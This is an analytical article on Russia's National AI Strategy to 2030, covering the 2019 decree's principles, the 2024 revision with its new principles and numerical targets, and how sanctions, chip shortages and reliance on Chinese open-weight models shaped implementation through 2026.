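# Russia's National AI Strategy to 2030: Its Principles, the 2024 Revision and What Followed

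## The 2019 decree and its seven principles

The National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 is the Russian state's main policy document on AI. President Vladimir Putin approved it on 10 October 2019 by Decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, and amended it in February 2024 by Decree No. 124. The strategy defines AI, sets goals for 2024 and 2030, and lists principles that those carrying it out must follow. Russia's AI law of July 2026 includes some of its ideas, and a proposal of 26 November 2026 would update the strategy and extend it to 2036.

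Several of the principles first appeared in Putin's speech on 30 May 2019 at a Moscow programming school. According to Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019), he called for "technological sovereignty", flexible legislation and protection of citizens' rights, and argued that anyone with a monopoly in AI would rule the world. The companies that stood to gain most from the strategy helped to write it. Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019) reported that Putin that same month ordered Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to gather ideas for developing AI, and the bank prepared a draft. The internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru and the oil company Gazprom Neft also took part, according to Markotkin and Chernenko's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (Carnegie, 2020).

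### Legal status

Under Article 90 of the Russian Constitution, presidential decrees are binding throughout the country and may not contravene the Constitution. The strategy Putin approved by this decree, however, is a strategic planning document. The 2014 federal law on strategic planning, *О стратегическом планировании в Российской Федерации*, defines such a document loosely, as documented information that public bodies and other participants in planning draw up, review and approve. Each participant is responsible, within its own powers, for the quality and timeliness of its planning.

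Russian lawyers have never agreed on what sort of law a strategy like this is. Mamyasheva (2023), in *The Legal Nature of Strategic Planning Acts*, traces the doubt to Soviet theorists of the mid-twentieth century, who noticed that planning directives addressed a wide, unnamed public but prescribed no particular conduct. Some scholars now class strategies as ordinary normative acts, while others see them only as statements of policy. Mamyasheva calls them mixed acts that combine descriptions of the state of affairs, a few legal norms, and instructions to particular bodies. They can have real effects, since a court may strike down a regulation whose drafters ignored a strategy. But they mostly set directions and indicators, and seldom create specific rights or duties.

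In Decree No. 490, Putin ordered the government to prepare a federal AI project by 15 December 2019, to report on progress every year, and to budget for the strategy from 2020 to 2030. Paragraph 3 makes the strategy the basis for federal and regional government programmes and for the plans of state corporations, state companies and companies with a state shareholding. It also mentions the strategic documents of "other organizations", without specifying which. The text gives citizens little to enforce, since it contains no penalty, complaints procedure or remedy in court. Someone refused a loan by an unexplained algorithm would have to find grounds for a challenge in another law.

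In *Legal Aspects of the Implementation of the National Strategy* (2019), Neznamov, a Sberbank executive and lawyer who helped draft the strategy, groups Russia with China and France as countries that rely mainly on planning documents and make little use of directly binding rules. He says South Korea relies more on laws for particular products, while the United States and the EU combine the two approaches. He still considers the principles plainly legal in character and expects them to shape later legislation. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, describes them as recommendations in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление* (2024), an article on principles for AI and their place in law. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the principles bind a ministry that writes an AI programme but are soft law for almost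 everyone else. Soft law consists of codes, concepts and strategies that guide conduct without creating duties enforceable in court.

### What counts as AI, and why Russia wanted a strategy

Paragraph 5 defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and that can match human results on specific tasks. The set includes infrastructure and data processing as well as software. This breadth suits a spending programme because it lets a data centre count as AI policy. The definition would work less well in court because, read literally, it excludes an image classifier that performs worse than a person. Neznamov stresses that the drafters meant the definition for the strategy alone.

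The strategy also distinguishes the narrow systems of the time from strong AI, its term for AI that can solve varied problems and adapt as a person does. Paragraph 9 acknowledges that the arrival of strong AI could also have negative consequences, and paragraph 30 makes strong AI an aim of basic research.

The strategy's motive is commercial and strategic. According to paragraph 16, a few leading firms are raising barriers on the world market to secure their dominance. According to paragraph 17, Russia needs the strategy to join the leading group and so keep its technological independence. Paragraph 18 forecasts that Russia will lag economically and technologically if it does too little. The Ministry of Economic Development of the Russian Federation's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warned more bluntly that without state attention, competing countries would divide the market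 among themselves.

The forecasts behind this urgency varied widely. The drafters expected the world AI market to grow from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion by 2024. Putin, according to TASS's *Putin approves National Strategy for AI until 2030* (2019), spoke of roughly $500 billion by the same year, presumably using a wider definition. But Russia did lag behind, as the drafters feared. Markotkin and Chernenko cite a count of 168 AI start-ups in Russia, compared with 1,013 in China and 6,903 in the United States. They saw no chance of Russia catching up with either, but thought it could lead in certain areas.

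### The seven principles

Paragraph 19 lists seven basic principles that must be followed when implementing the strategy. Many summaries list only five, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, named all seven in its October 2019 analysis.

The first principle is the protection of human rights and liberties. It covers rights that Russian and international law already guarantee, so it adds no new right against an AI system. The only right the drafters name is the right to work, and they pair it with the opportunity to acquire the knowledge and skills needed in a digital economy, which suggests that their main concern here was jobs.

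The principle of security (the Russian word also means safety) rules out using AI to harm people or organisations intentionally. It also requires those in charge to prevent and minimise the risks of other negative consequences. The principle is not a position on weapons. CSET noted that the strategy does not directly address defence, although the Russian military was then pursuing robotics and unmanned systems.

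Transparency means that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and how it reaches its results. Users of AI products should also have access, without discrimination, to information about the algorithms those products use.

Under the principle of technological sovereignty, the state is to achieve the necessary level of Russian self-sufficiency in AI, partly by preferring domestic technology. The decree does not specify what level is necessary.

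Integrity of the innovation cycle requires close cooperation between researchers and the "real" sector of the economy, the businesses that produce goods and services. Reasonable thrift requires officials to give priority to using and adapting existing policy measures. This principle has little to do with AI itself, but it explains why paragraph 31 routes research support mainly through existing channels.

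The last principle, support for competition, calls for market relations to develop and forbids actions that restrict competition between Russian organisations working in AI.

The principles on rights, security and transparency concern what AI may do to people. The other four are about industrial policy and will seem out of place to a reader who expects a code of ethics.

### Goals and deadlines

Paragraph 23 sets the goals of a better quality of life, national security and public order, and lasting economic competitiveness, including a leading position in AI worldwide. Paragraph 24 turns these goals into six objectives, and later paragraphs set deadlines for them.

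| Objective | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Support research | Significantly more articles, citations, registered inventions and solutions in practical use | No separate deadline |
| Develop software | A larger Russian contribution to open-source AI libraries, with Russian libraries in worldwide use | Russian developers among the leaders of the world market |
| Improve data | Datasets with common labelling methods, open to Russian organisations on public platforms | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks |
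| Improve access to hardware | High-performance data centres, and Russian microprocessors that match global ones | Russian microprocessors in wide use at home and abroad, and new computing architectures |
| Train specialists and inform the public | Significantly more people with AI skills, and attractive pay | World-class teaching and no shortage of specialists |
| Regulate AI | The legal conditions that the strategy needs | A flexible system that guarantees public safety and stimulates development |

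None of these deadlines has a numerical target. Paragraph 56 left target values to an action plan that the government had yet to write, and CSET criticised the vague metrics, uncertain funding and lack of an enforcement mechanism. According to Markotkin and Chernenko, a separate road map from Sberbank projected spending of 244 billion rubles through 2024, including 112 billion from Sberbank and 91 billion from the federal budget.

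The strategy's goals for microprocessors, for example, have no numerical targets. Paragraph 42 provides for state support for designing and producing fast, energy-efficient Russian processors and for buying the intellectual property they need. Paragraph 43 sets the goal for 2024 that Russian microprocessors be no worse than their global equivalents in speed and energy efficiency. Under paragraph 44, working models were to be widespread on Russian and world markets by 2030 and used in specialised data centres and smart devices.

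It was sensible to put design before sales, but Russian engineers had only four or five years for the first step, and the drafters named no chip as a benchmark. An official could compare a Russian processor with the best foreign accelerator for training neural networks, or with an ordinary office processor, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the target had been met. Paragraph 43 requires only that Russian firms develop the chips, so a good prototype might satisfy it without a factory to produce it in quantity. Foreign makers would also keep improving their products, which made parity in 2024 a much harder target than parity in 2019.

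Paragraph 59 provides for the president to amend the strategy every three years based on monitoring, but the February 2024 revision came more than four years after the 2019 decree.

### Tensions in the text

Transparency is the hardest principle to reconcile with the rest of the strategy. Paragraph 19 makes intelligibility obligatory, but paragraph 8 describes neural networks as extremely difficult to interpret and gives this as one reason for low trust in AI. Paragraph 5 also lists interpretable data processing among the "prospective" methods that researchers have yet to develop, so by its own account the strategy required something the technology could not yet do.

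Kharitonova (2025), in *Legal Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reports that Chinese researchers separate formal transparency, the disclosure of basic information about a system, from substantive transparency, an explanation that people can follow. Paragraph 19 requires both. A ministry that bought a neural network in 2019 could have published a description of the algorithm, but it could hardly have promised a true account of why the network produced each result. The principle therefore makes most sense as a duty to disclose what one can, together with a goal for research, although the word "obligatory" does not suggest that reading.

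Competition and sovereignty are formally compatible because paragraph 19 protects competition only between Russian organisations. A state company may therefore choose a Russian product over a better foreign one without breaching either principle. This leaves Russian developers under less pressure from the strongest rivals, although under paragraph 12 they are expected to win a significant share of the world market. It is also somewhat ironic to respond to the barriers in paragraph 16 with a preference for domestic products.

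In November 2019, the companies behind the strategy formed an alliance to coordinate business and science in carrying it out. The Ministry of Economic Development also announced a government subcommittee on AI, with Sberbank's head, Herman Gref, as co-chair. Markotkin and Chernenko concluded that large companies, not start-ups, would drive Russian AI. Paragraph 19 does not forbid that outcome, but a small competitor of Sberbank would have had reason to doubt that the bank's allies would apply the principle of competition fairly among Russian firms.

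The provisions on regulation are harder to reconcile. The strategy warns in paragraph 48 that excessive regulation could significantly slow AI development and adoption. In paragraph 49 it calls for legal conditions that allow AI systems to make individual decisions, including in the work of public authorities. The exceptions are decisions that might infringe people's rights and legitimate interests, and state functions that protect the safety of the public and the nation.

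The scope of the exception depends on how broadly "might" is read. Suppose an agency lets an AI system handle applications for a benefit. Approvals harm no applicant, but any refusal might be wrongful, and nobody knows in advance which applications the system will refuse. A broad reading would keep people in charge of nearly every decision that matters to a citizen, while a narrow one would let the agency delegate freely and leave the victims of errors to complain afterwards. They could do that only if someone could explain the decision to them. The strategy does not name a body to choose between these readings.

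Data policy raises a similar problem. Paragraph 38 provides for medical and video surveillance data to be placed on public platforms, with priority access for Russian public authorities and organisations. Paragraph 40 requires reliable protection of personal data, but the strategy contains no guidance on how officials should weigh that protection against developers' demand for more data.

### Was it too early for principles?

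In her 2024 article, Kharitonova argues that it is too early to write AI principles into legislation, because the technology is still taking shape and countries' approaches differ too much for rules to be effective or adequate yet. She would start with technical standards. An authority could then certify software against them and penalise developers who break the principles they contain. She objects more to putting principles in statutes than in strategies, which she lists among the documents that could contain them.

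The case for stating principles early is that Russia had little other AI law. Neznamov noted in 2019 that the country had almost no rules specific to AI, so the strategy's principles could guide later ones. In *Принцип прозрачности искусственного интеллекта в системе принципов российского права*, Medvedev (2023) found that Russian AI law still consisted largely of programmes and strategies, and proposed transparency as a principle of AI legislation. Even Kharitonova concedes that legal principles matter most where detailed rules are missing, because those who apply the law have nothing else to turn to.

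Kharitonova's 2025 article also takes up the Collingridge dilemma, drawing on Chinese scholars. Early in a technology's life, its risks are hard to predict but control is still relatively easy; once it has gathered momentum, control becomes very limited. This supports acting early, but also being cautious about what the rules say, since early lawmakers are guessing. Broad principles are a reasonable response, because they commit the state to a direction and do little harm if the guess about details proves wrong. They also give standards writers a goal, since nobody writes a standard for explainability without first deciding that systems ought to be explainable. Kharitonova's case is stronger on enforcement, because until a standard sets how much explanation is enough, an inspector cannot tell whether a system satisfies paragraph 19.

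## The February 2024 revision

Putin signed Decree No. 124 on 15 February 2024. It took effect the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. TASS reported that the changes ran to around 40 pages. The decree expanded paragraph 19 from seven principles to eleven, added seven principles for regulation in paragraph 51.10, and set numerical targets for 2030, which the 2019 text lacked.

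### Why the strategy was reopened

The strategy was supposed to be amended every three years, so a revision was due in October 2022. The delay let the drafters take account of generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). mednet.ru's *Правовое регулирование ИИ* (2024), a digest of Russian AI law and policy, lists some of the observations they added. Some models in 2022 already had more than 1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Search companies were announcing products with large models only weeks after the scientific papers on those models appeared. Investors put $92 billion into AI companies in 2022, 1.7 times as much as in 2019. AI accounted for 1% of job vacancies in Russia and 2% in the United States.

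Industry again took part in the drafting. Osadchuk (2025), in an article on AI as a research tool, writes that an AI working group at his organisation, the non-profit Digital Economy, was actively involved in 2023. The group's members came from business, science, education and federal agencies.

*What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) reports that officials at a September 2023 government session, chaired by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, agreed that Russia should become a comfortable jurisdiction for developing safe AI. According to www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench* (2023), Putin went further at an AI conference that November, saying he wanted Russia to be among the world's "most comfortable jurisdictions" for AI from early 2024 and promising more supercomputing power for generative models.

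Sanctions were the other reason for the revision. TASS quotes a new passage saying that "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" and other market changes of 2022 and 2023 had created new challenges for Russia, including shortages of computing capacity, domestic AI products, skilled people and innovative research. The 2019 strategy had blamed a few dominant firms for the barriers on the world market, and the revision blamed foreign governments as well.

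The remedies involve a lot of state direction. Neznamov and his co-authors, who all work at Sberbank, list guaranteed demand for cloud computing, cheap loans for equipment, and a requirement that recipients of subsidies adopt AI. They also count 28 areas for regulation, compared with nine in 2019. By their account, much of this regulatory work eases development by giving developers access to data and removing legal obstacles to large models.

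### Paragraph 19 after the revision

Kaspersky's *AI regulation in Russia* (2024) notes that those who carry out the strategy must still follow paragraph 19. The revision keeps the names of the principles on human rights, transparency, the innovation cycle and competition. It replaces reasonable thrift with "effective use of AI technologies" and makes larger changes to the principles on security and technological sovereignty.

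The security principle now covers personal data and data with restricted access. The principles did not previously mention personal data, so the change gives its protection more weight, but this protection still conflicts with developers' demand for data. Neznamov and colleagues describe anonymisation, including that of health data, as a key tool for opening data to developers. Anonymisation can serve both aims up to a point, but a hospital that removes every identifying detail from its records may also remove what makes them useful for training.

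Under the revised principle, technological sovereignty depends on domestic hardware and software in the long run. This is easier to check than the undefined "necessary" level of 2019, because an auditor can find out who designed a processor or wrote a program. But "in the long run" has no date, so a ministry can keep buying foreign chips for years and still claim to be following the principle. The shortage of computing capacity that the strategy describes probably left little choice but to omit a deadline.

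The decree also added four principles:

- openness and accessibility, with exemptions for public administration and the defence industry;
- continuity, a word that in Russian (*преемственность*) implies building on what already exists;
- protection of users, with liability matched to the harm done;
- reliability of source data.

The exemption for the defence industry is unsurprising. The one for public administration matters more to ordinary people, who can't switch tax offices or benefits agencies the way they can switch banks. Transparency remains a separate principle, so on a natural reading an exempt agency should still be able to explain how its system reaches a result, but an official who wanted to keep the system closed could cite the exemption.

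The user-protection principle in paragraph 19 now ties liability to the consequences of harm. Liability should be greater if an AI system misreads a scan and a patient loses months of treatment than if it recommends a bad film. The principle is guidance for future legislation and gives the patient no new claim in court. It also does not settle whether someone such as the developer, the hospital or the doctor should pay.

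Reliability of source data is the most technical of the added principles and perhaps the easiest to defend, because a model trained on false or unbalanced records will tend to reproduce their faults, however well its developers follow the other principles.

### Principles for lawmakers: paragraph 51.10

Paragraph 19 covers the development and use of AI. Paragraph 51.10 is for the people who write the rules and, according to mednet.ru, contains seven principles: security, a humanistic approach, respect for human autonomy and free will, non-discrimination, a risk-based approach, responsibility, and qualified expert assessment.

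Under the humanistic approach, human rights and freedoms are the highest value, wording close to Article 2 of the Russian Constitution. The risk-based approach means stricter rules where AI could do more damage. Kaspersky says that, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories, Russia concentrates on the areas where it considers strict regulation critically necessary. Expert assessment requires AI specialists to review draft regulations. This should catch technically unworkable rules, although many of the best-qualified reviewers will work for the companies being regulated.

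The principle of responsibility is the most demanding. It forbids people to delegate a "responsible moral choice" to an AI system, including any decision that could affect a person's life or health. It also forbids them to delegate responsibility for the consequences. A natural or legal person is always responsible for what an AI system does.

The rule on consequences is clear and useful because it stops a company from blaming its software, but the rule on decisions is much harder to apply. A driverless car decides many times a minute how hard to brake, and each of those decisions could affect someone's life. Yet Russia has been developing rules for driverless vehicles in regulatory sandboxes (trials under special legal conditions), and Neznamov and colleagues list government resolutions on them from March 2022 onwards. Read literally, the principle would forbid those trials. One could argue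 that the engineers and officials who set the car's limits make the moral choice, and that the car only carries it out when it brakes. This seems the only workable reading, but it weakens the ban considerably, because the makers of almost any automated system could say the same.

The ban is also narrower in one respect than the exception for people's rights in paragraph 49 of the 2019 text. A wrongly refused loan might fall under that exception but would rarely count as a decision about life or health.

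Non-discrimination has a different weakness. Zharova (2025), a legal scholar at the Russian Academy of Sciences, points out in *Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence in Ensuring National Security* that the state may want to process data by otherwise discriminatory criteria to counter a threat. She expects the state always to put national security ahead of equality when the two conflict. She is describing how states behave and does not propose a limit. Without one, the principle is likely to be overridden in policing and border control, where a mistaken classification can do people the most harm.

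### Security in two senses

The Russian word *безопасность*, which means both safety and security, appears in both lists. In a legal commentary on the revision, Petrochenkov criticises its use in two senses, since it concerns harm to people in one list and national security in the other. Zharova's account of paragraph 51.10 supports the objection. She writes that developers of AI that could damage national security must meet the information security requirements for trusted AI technologies.

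The ambiguity could matter in practice, because people could cite the principle of security both for and against publishing the same information. If a city installed face recognition in its metro, for example, passengers' safety would depend partly on how often the system picked out the wrong person, and publishing the error rates would help outsiders check this. An official concerned with national security might want to keep those rates secret in case they helped someone evade the cameras.

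The drafters could have avoided most of the confusion by writing "safety of the person" in paragraph 19 and "national security" in paragraph 51.10. They could then have stated which prevails in a conflict, but that choice is the difficult part, and better wording cannot settle it. Petrochenkov still judges the revision favourably overall, which is reasonable, since the 2024 text at least deals with discrimination, autonomy and responsibility, which the seven principles of 2019 did not mention by name.

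The revision introduced a category of trusted AI technologies. The definition, which Zharova quotes, requires them to meet security standards, take account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and exclude the possibility of harming people, violating their basic rights, or damaging the interests of society and the state. The strategy makes these technologies compulsory in areas where AI could damage Russia's security, and the government is to list those areas. It also provides for certification of AI products, which mednet.ru describes as mandatory for operators of critical information infrastructure and voluntary for other organisations.

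Certifiers will have trouble with this definition. Under paragraph 19, people should prevent and minimise risks, whereas a trusted technology must exclude any possibility of harm, a standard that no medical device or car could meet. Zharova also found that Russian technical standards and the country's voluntary AI ethics code explain non-discrimination and objectivity but do not define ethics as a separate principle. An inspector could therefore test a model for biased results but would have no criteria for judging whether it is ethical.

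### New definitions

Neznamov and colleagues count ten new definitions. DataGuidance's *Russia* names four of them: dataset, AI model, large generative model and strong AI. Osadchuk explains the main terms for models as follows:

- a large foundation model has at least 1 billion parameters and serves for many different tasks;
- a large language model interprets and creates text;
- a large generative model interprets and creates several kinds of data, such as text, images and video.

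The threshold of 1 billion parameters was low even in 2024. The revised strategy's own survey of the field mentions some models a thousand times larger. A low threshold suits a support programme because it lets smaller Russian developers qualify, but it does little to identify which models are powerful enough to need special rules. Lawmakers used the same figure in the AI law of 2026.

According to Neznamov and colleagues, the revision also provides for future rules that would define the limits of developers' responsibility for large generative models and let developers train them on large bodies of data. Those rules could easily set the limits so generously that the duty to match liability to harm would fall entirely on whoever used the model.

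Strong AI was already a research aim in 2019. The revised strategy calls for creating the conditions for it, though Osadchuk describes it as an ideal that remains out of reach.

### The targets for 2030

The 2024 version sets target values in the strategy itself, with 2022 as the base year. mednet.ru lists the main ones:

| Indicator | 2022 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum capacity of all AI supercomputers in Russia | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
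| Growth in GDP from the use of AI | 0.2 trillion rubles | 11.2 trillion rubles, cumulative |
| AI development and implementation services, per year | 12 billion rubles | 60 billion rubles |
| Organisations' spending on adopting and using AI, per year | 123 billion rubles | 850 billion rubles |
| Priority sectors with a high AI readiness score | 12% | 95% |
| Workers with skills in using AI | 5% | 80% |
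| University graduates in AI, per year | 3,048 | 15,500 |
| Russian papers at top-rated (A*) AI conferences, per year | 113 | 450 |
| Russian papers in top-quartile journals on an approved list, per year | 103 | 450 |
| Public trust in AI | 55% | 80% |

The GDP target of 11.2 trillion rubles by 2030 is a running total, so it does not imply a 56-fold increase in the annual contribution. If the count starts in 2023, the target requires an average of 1.4 trillion rubles a year, seven times the 2022 level. Averyanov (2025), in a dissertation on Russia's AI strategy, gives the government's aim as a contribution of at least 6% of GDP by 2030 and doubts that current measures are sufficient. The two figures appear to be related, because he also cites an expert estimate that equates 4 to 7 trillion rubles with 4% of GDP. At the upper end of that estimate, 11.2 trillion would be about 6% of one year's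 GDP. The 6% figure therefore looks like several years of gains divided by a single year's GDP, which makes the target sound far more ambitious than it is.

As a rough check, if spending rises in a straight line from 123 billion rubles to the target of 850 billion, organisations will spend about 4.3 trillion rubles between 2023 and 2030. Leaving aside earlier investment, each ruble would have to bring in about 2.6 rubles of extra output by 2030. That is optimistic but not absurd, although much depends on how statisticians separate the effect of AI from other changes in a firm.

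The 60 billion rubles of AI services planned for 2030 equal only 7% of planned AI spending, down from about 10% in 2022. Firms may spend the rest on equipment, licences and their own staff, so Russia could meet its adoption target without much of an independent domestic AI services industry.

The computing power indicator adds up the maximum capacity of AI supercomputers. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but a chip performs many more calculations per second at low numerical precision than at high precision. The indicator, as mednet.ru gives it, does not specify which precision to use, so officials could come much closer to the target just by counting at a lower precision.

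The 95% readiness target is the share of priority sectors that score highly on an index, not the share of firms that will use AI. Whether it is met depends largely on where the index makers set the threshold for a high score. The 80% target for workers similarly depends on what counts as a skill. It is plausible if asking a chatbot to draft a letter is enough, but much harder to reach if workers must be able to judge when the draft is wrong.

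Public trust, a measure of opinion, is the only one of these indicators that relates directly to the principles of rights, security and transparency. A ministry could raise it by making systems safer and explaining them better, or by running an advertising campaign. None of the main indicators counts wrongful decisions, complaints or successful appeals, which would help show whether a rise in trust came from better systems or from publicity.

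## Carrying out the strategy under sanctions, 2020 to 2026

The government had been funding the strategy for little more than a year when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western sanctions then cut developers off from most of the foreign hardware they had expected to buy. By late 2026 Russia had several working language models, and a growing number of public bodies were using AI. It still made no advanced processors, and most of its leading models were adapted from Chinese ones.

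### The federal project and its money

The Ministry of Economic Development expected the government to approve the federal AI project, the strategy's main spending programme, in December 2019. The project's passport (2020), the official document that defines it, is an annex to a government commission's minutes dated 27 August 2020. The project was part of a larger national programme, Digital Economy.

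Russia's national AI portal lists the project's budget as 24.1 billion rubles of public money and 5.1 billion from other sources. The public money was about a quarter of the federal funding projected in Sberbank's 2019 road map.

Actual spending is easier to trace for Digital Economy as a whole than for the AI project. According to КОРУС Консалтинг's *«Цифровая экономика» в декабре 2024 г. добрала 35% недостающих расходов* (2025), the government spent 145.7 billion rubles on the programme in 2024, or 99.7% of the plan, though this figure doesn't show what the money bought. By the start of December it had spent 64.3%, so more than a third of the year's money went out in the last month. A director at the consultancy calls this common practice and denies that officials were simply rushing to use up their budgets.

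The Accounts Chamber, Russia's state auditor, devoted an issue of its 2025 bulletin to technological sovereignty. The foreword describes wider state support as a key condition for more investment and, through it, greater sovereignty. It does not assess whether the AI money was well spent.

The science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* reports 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals in 2024, against a plan of 90. But the revised strategy gives a baseline of 103 such papers for 2022, so unless the two journal lists differ a lot, the 2024 target was below what researchers had already achieved. The ministry also counts 111 papers at top-rated conferences in 2024, compared with the strategy's 2022 baseline of 113. If both counts use the same conferences, conference output had not grown in two years and would have to quadruple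 to reach the 2030 target.

In 2025 the government moved its AI work into a new national project, Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State, which has nine parts according to digital.tatarstan.ru's *"Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" National project* (2026). That June it announced an AI Development Center under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko. The center's main job is to pick AI systems that work and spread them to other regions and agencies, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established* (2025). Grigorenko later put the completion rate for digital activities planned for 2025 at 99.9%, according to AK&M (2026). The figure covers digitalisation in general, not just AI, and a ministry can complete an activity such as a training course without improving anyone's work.

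### What sanctions cut off

Training a large model means repeating simple arithmetic over trillions of fragments of text, which developers do on thousands of specialised processors working in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that US sanctions have halted Russia's imports of them and that its supercomputers, which date from before the invasion, run on older Nvidia chips. The Atlantic Council cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. That figure does not include some shipments through third countries, so the true fall was probably smaller.

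Russian companies could design their own processors but relied on foreign factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, to make them. US export rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and TSMC stopped filling Russian orders in 2022.

Developers without chips can normally rent them from a cloud provider, but Gateway House, an Indian think tank, notes that Microsoft and Oracle suspended their Russian operations. Domestic data centres have little room to grow. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts the capacity of all Russian data centres at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts. One campus of the American company xAI, near Memphis, already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. Utilities in the Moscow region, where most Russian AI developers work, are refusing to connect new data centres to the grid.

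The war has also damaged existing capacity. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sberbank and Yandex facilities that made up about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data, and full repairs may take six months. Putin has since signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. This makes the companies' services harder to destroy but fits poorly with a strategy of self-sufficiency.

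Funding is also short. bne IntelliNews estimates that all Russian companies together have an AI hardware budget of $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were expected to invest at least $635 billion in 2026. The American figure includes spending on things other than AI, but it is more than 250 times the Russian one. The ministry's 2019 plan had relied on a state investment fund to bring in foreign partners, and the United States imposed sanctions on that fund in February 2022. The EU was still expanding its own sanctions in November 2026, when it added Alexander Chachava, a co-owner of Yandex, as reported in CNews' *Европа ввела санкции против создательницы Wildberries и совладельца «Яндекса»* (2026).

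Many of the people who might have worked around these problems have left. The Atlantic Council argues that the emigration of scientists and cuts to civilian research have weakened Russia's research base. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for Carnegie, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) gives the example of Nebius, a company that Yandex founder Arkady Volozh set up in the Netherlands. Nebius now has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Building that kind of capacity in Russia was one of the strategy's main aims.

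### Workarounds

Companies first turned to indirect imports. RFE/RL (2025) described purchases through countries such as Kazakhstan, which could supply only small quantities, slowly, and without a warranty that Nvidia would honour. bne IntelliNews, citing the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, reports that this trade has since fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and says that Nvidia can now use network delays to work out which country a chip is in and block it.

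Kazakhstan may become more useful to Russian companies for running AI systems than for buying chips. One of its banks, Freedom Holding, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips, and in November 2026 President Tokayev told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the country. Whether Russian companies could use American chips there would depend on the US government as well as Kazakhstan's.

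Chinese hardware is the other obvious replacement. VTB, a large state bank, began installing Chinese graphics processors in March 2026 and says they perform reliably, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*. The bank uses them for speech recognition, text analysis and generative models. Sberbank needs far more of them to train its own large models, and its prospects are worse. Its head, Herman Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss the most advanced chips, but a source told Reuters the talks were inconclusive. Chinese makers serve domestic customers first. Software is another obstacle, because most language models depend on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin acknowledged this, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet.

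Developers can also design models that need less computing power. Sberbank's GigaChat models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each fragment of text. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the bank's developers, describes a model with 20 billion parameters that uses about 3.3 billion at a time and trains twice as fast as a conventional model of comparable size. Сергеева (2026) reports in *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* that a version of GigaChat 4 with 37 billion parameters needs only one or two graphics cards to run. That suits a company that wants to run AI on its own premises, but it does not reduce the cost of training the largest models.

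The cheapest workaround is to use foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On Yandex's cloud platform, the company's own models processed only 54% of text in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which cites the business daily Kommersant. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek processed 21.2% and 13.5%, and an open model from OpenAI processed 7.5%. Other firms buy access to closed Western models from unofficial resellers. They spend 100 to 150 million a month, presumably in rubles, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ к зарубежным ИИ* (2026). This market hardly existed at the end of 2025.

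### Where the leading models come from

Most of the Russian industry builds on open-weight models, which is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. Training from scratch means starting with random parameters, also called weights, and adjusting them until the model predicts text well. Developers who build on an open-weight model start with weights that someone else has already adjusted and continue training with Russian texts. The table is based on bne IntelliNews, which draws on tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe and on Yandex's documentation.

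| Developer | Model | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Sberbank | GigaChat | Random weights; design influenced by DeepSeek |
| Yandex | Alice AI LLM | Weights of Qwen3-235B |
| T-Bank | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B |
| MTS, a mobile operator | Cotype | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| Wildberries, an online retailer | BerryLM | A version of Qwen |

Starting from Qwen's weights is a sensible choice for a company short of processors. Yandex says it does so because this cuts training time by an order of magnitude. T-Bank estimates that it saves up to 90% of the cost, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. By comparison, Vedomosti (2026) reported in *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* that experts put the cost of Sberbank's latest and largest model at 4 to 6 billion rubles, between a sixth and a quarter of the federal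 AI project's public budget.

The origin of GigaChat is less clear than the table suggests. In January 2025 The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's code formed the basis of GigaChat MAX. Sberbank's developers say in *GigaChat Family* that they trained their models from scratch, and the project page for GigaChat 3 describes that model as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained on the bank's own collection of texts. These accounts are compatible if Sberbank borrowed published designs and code and then trained its own weights. Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests found Qwen in the other four models but not in GigaChat.

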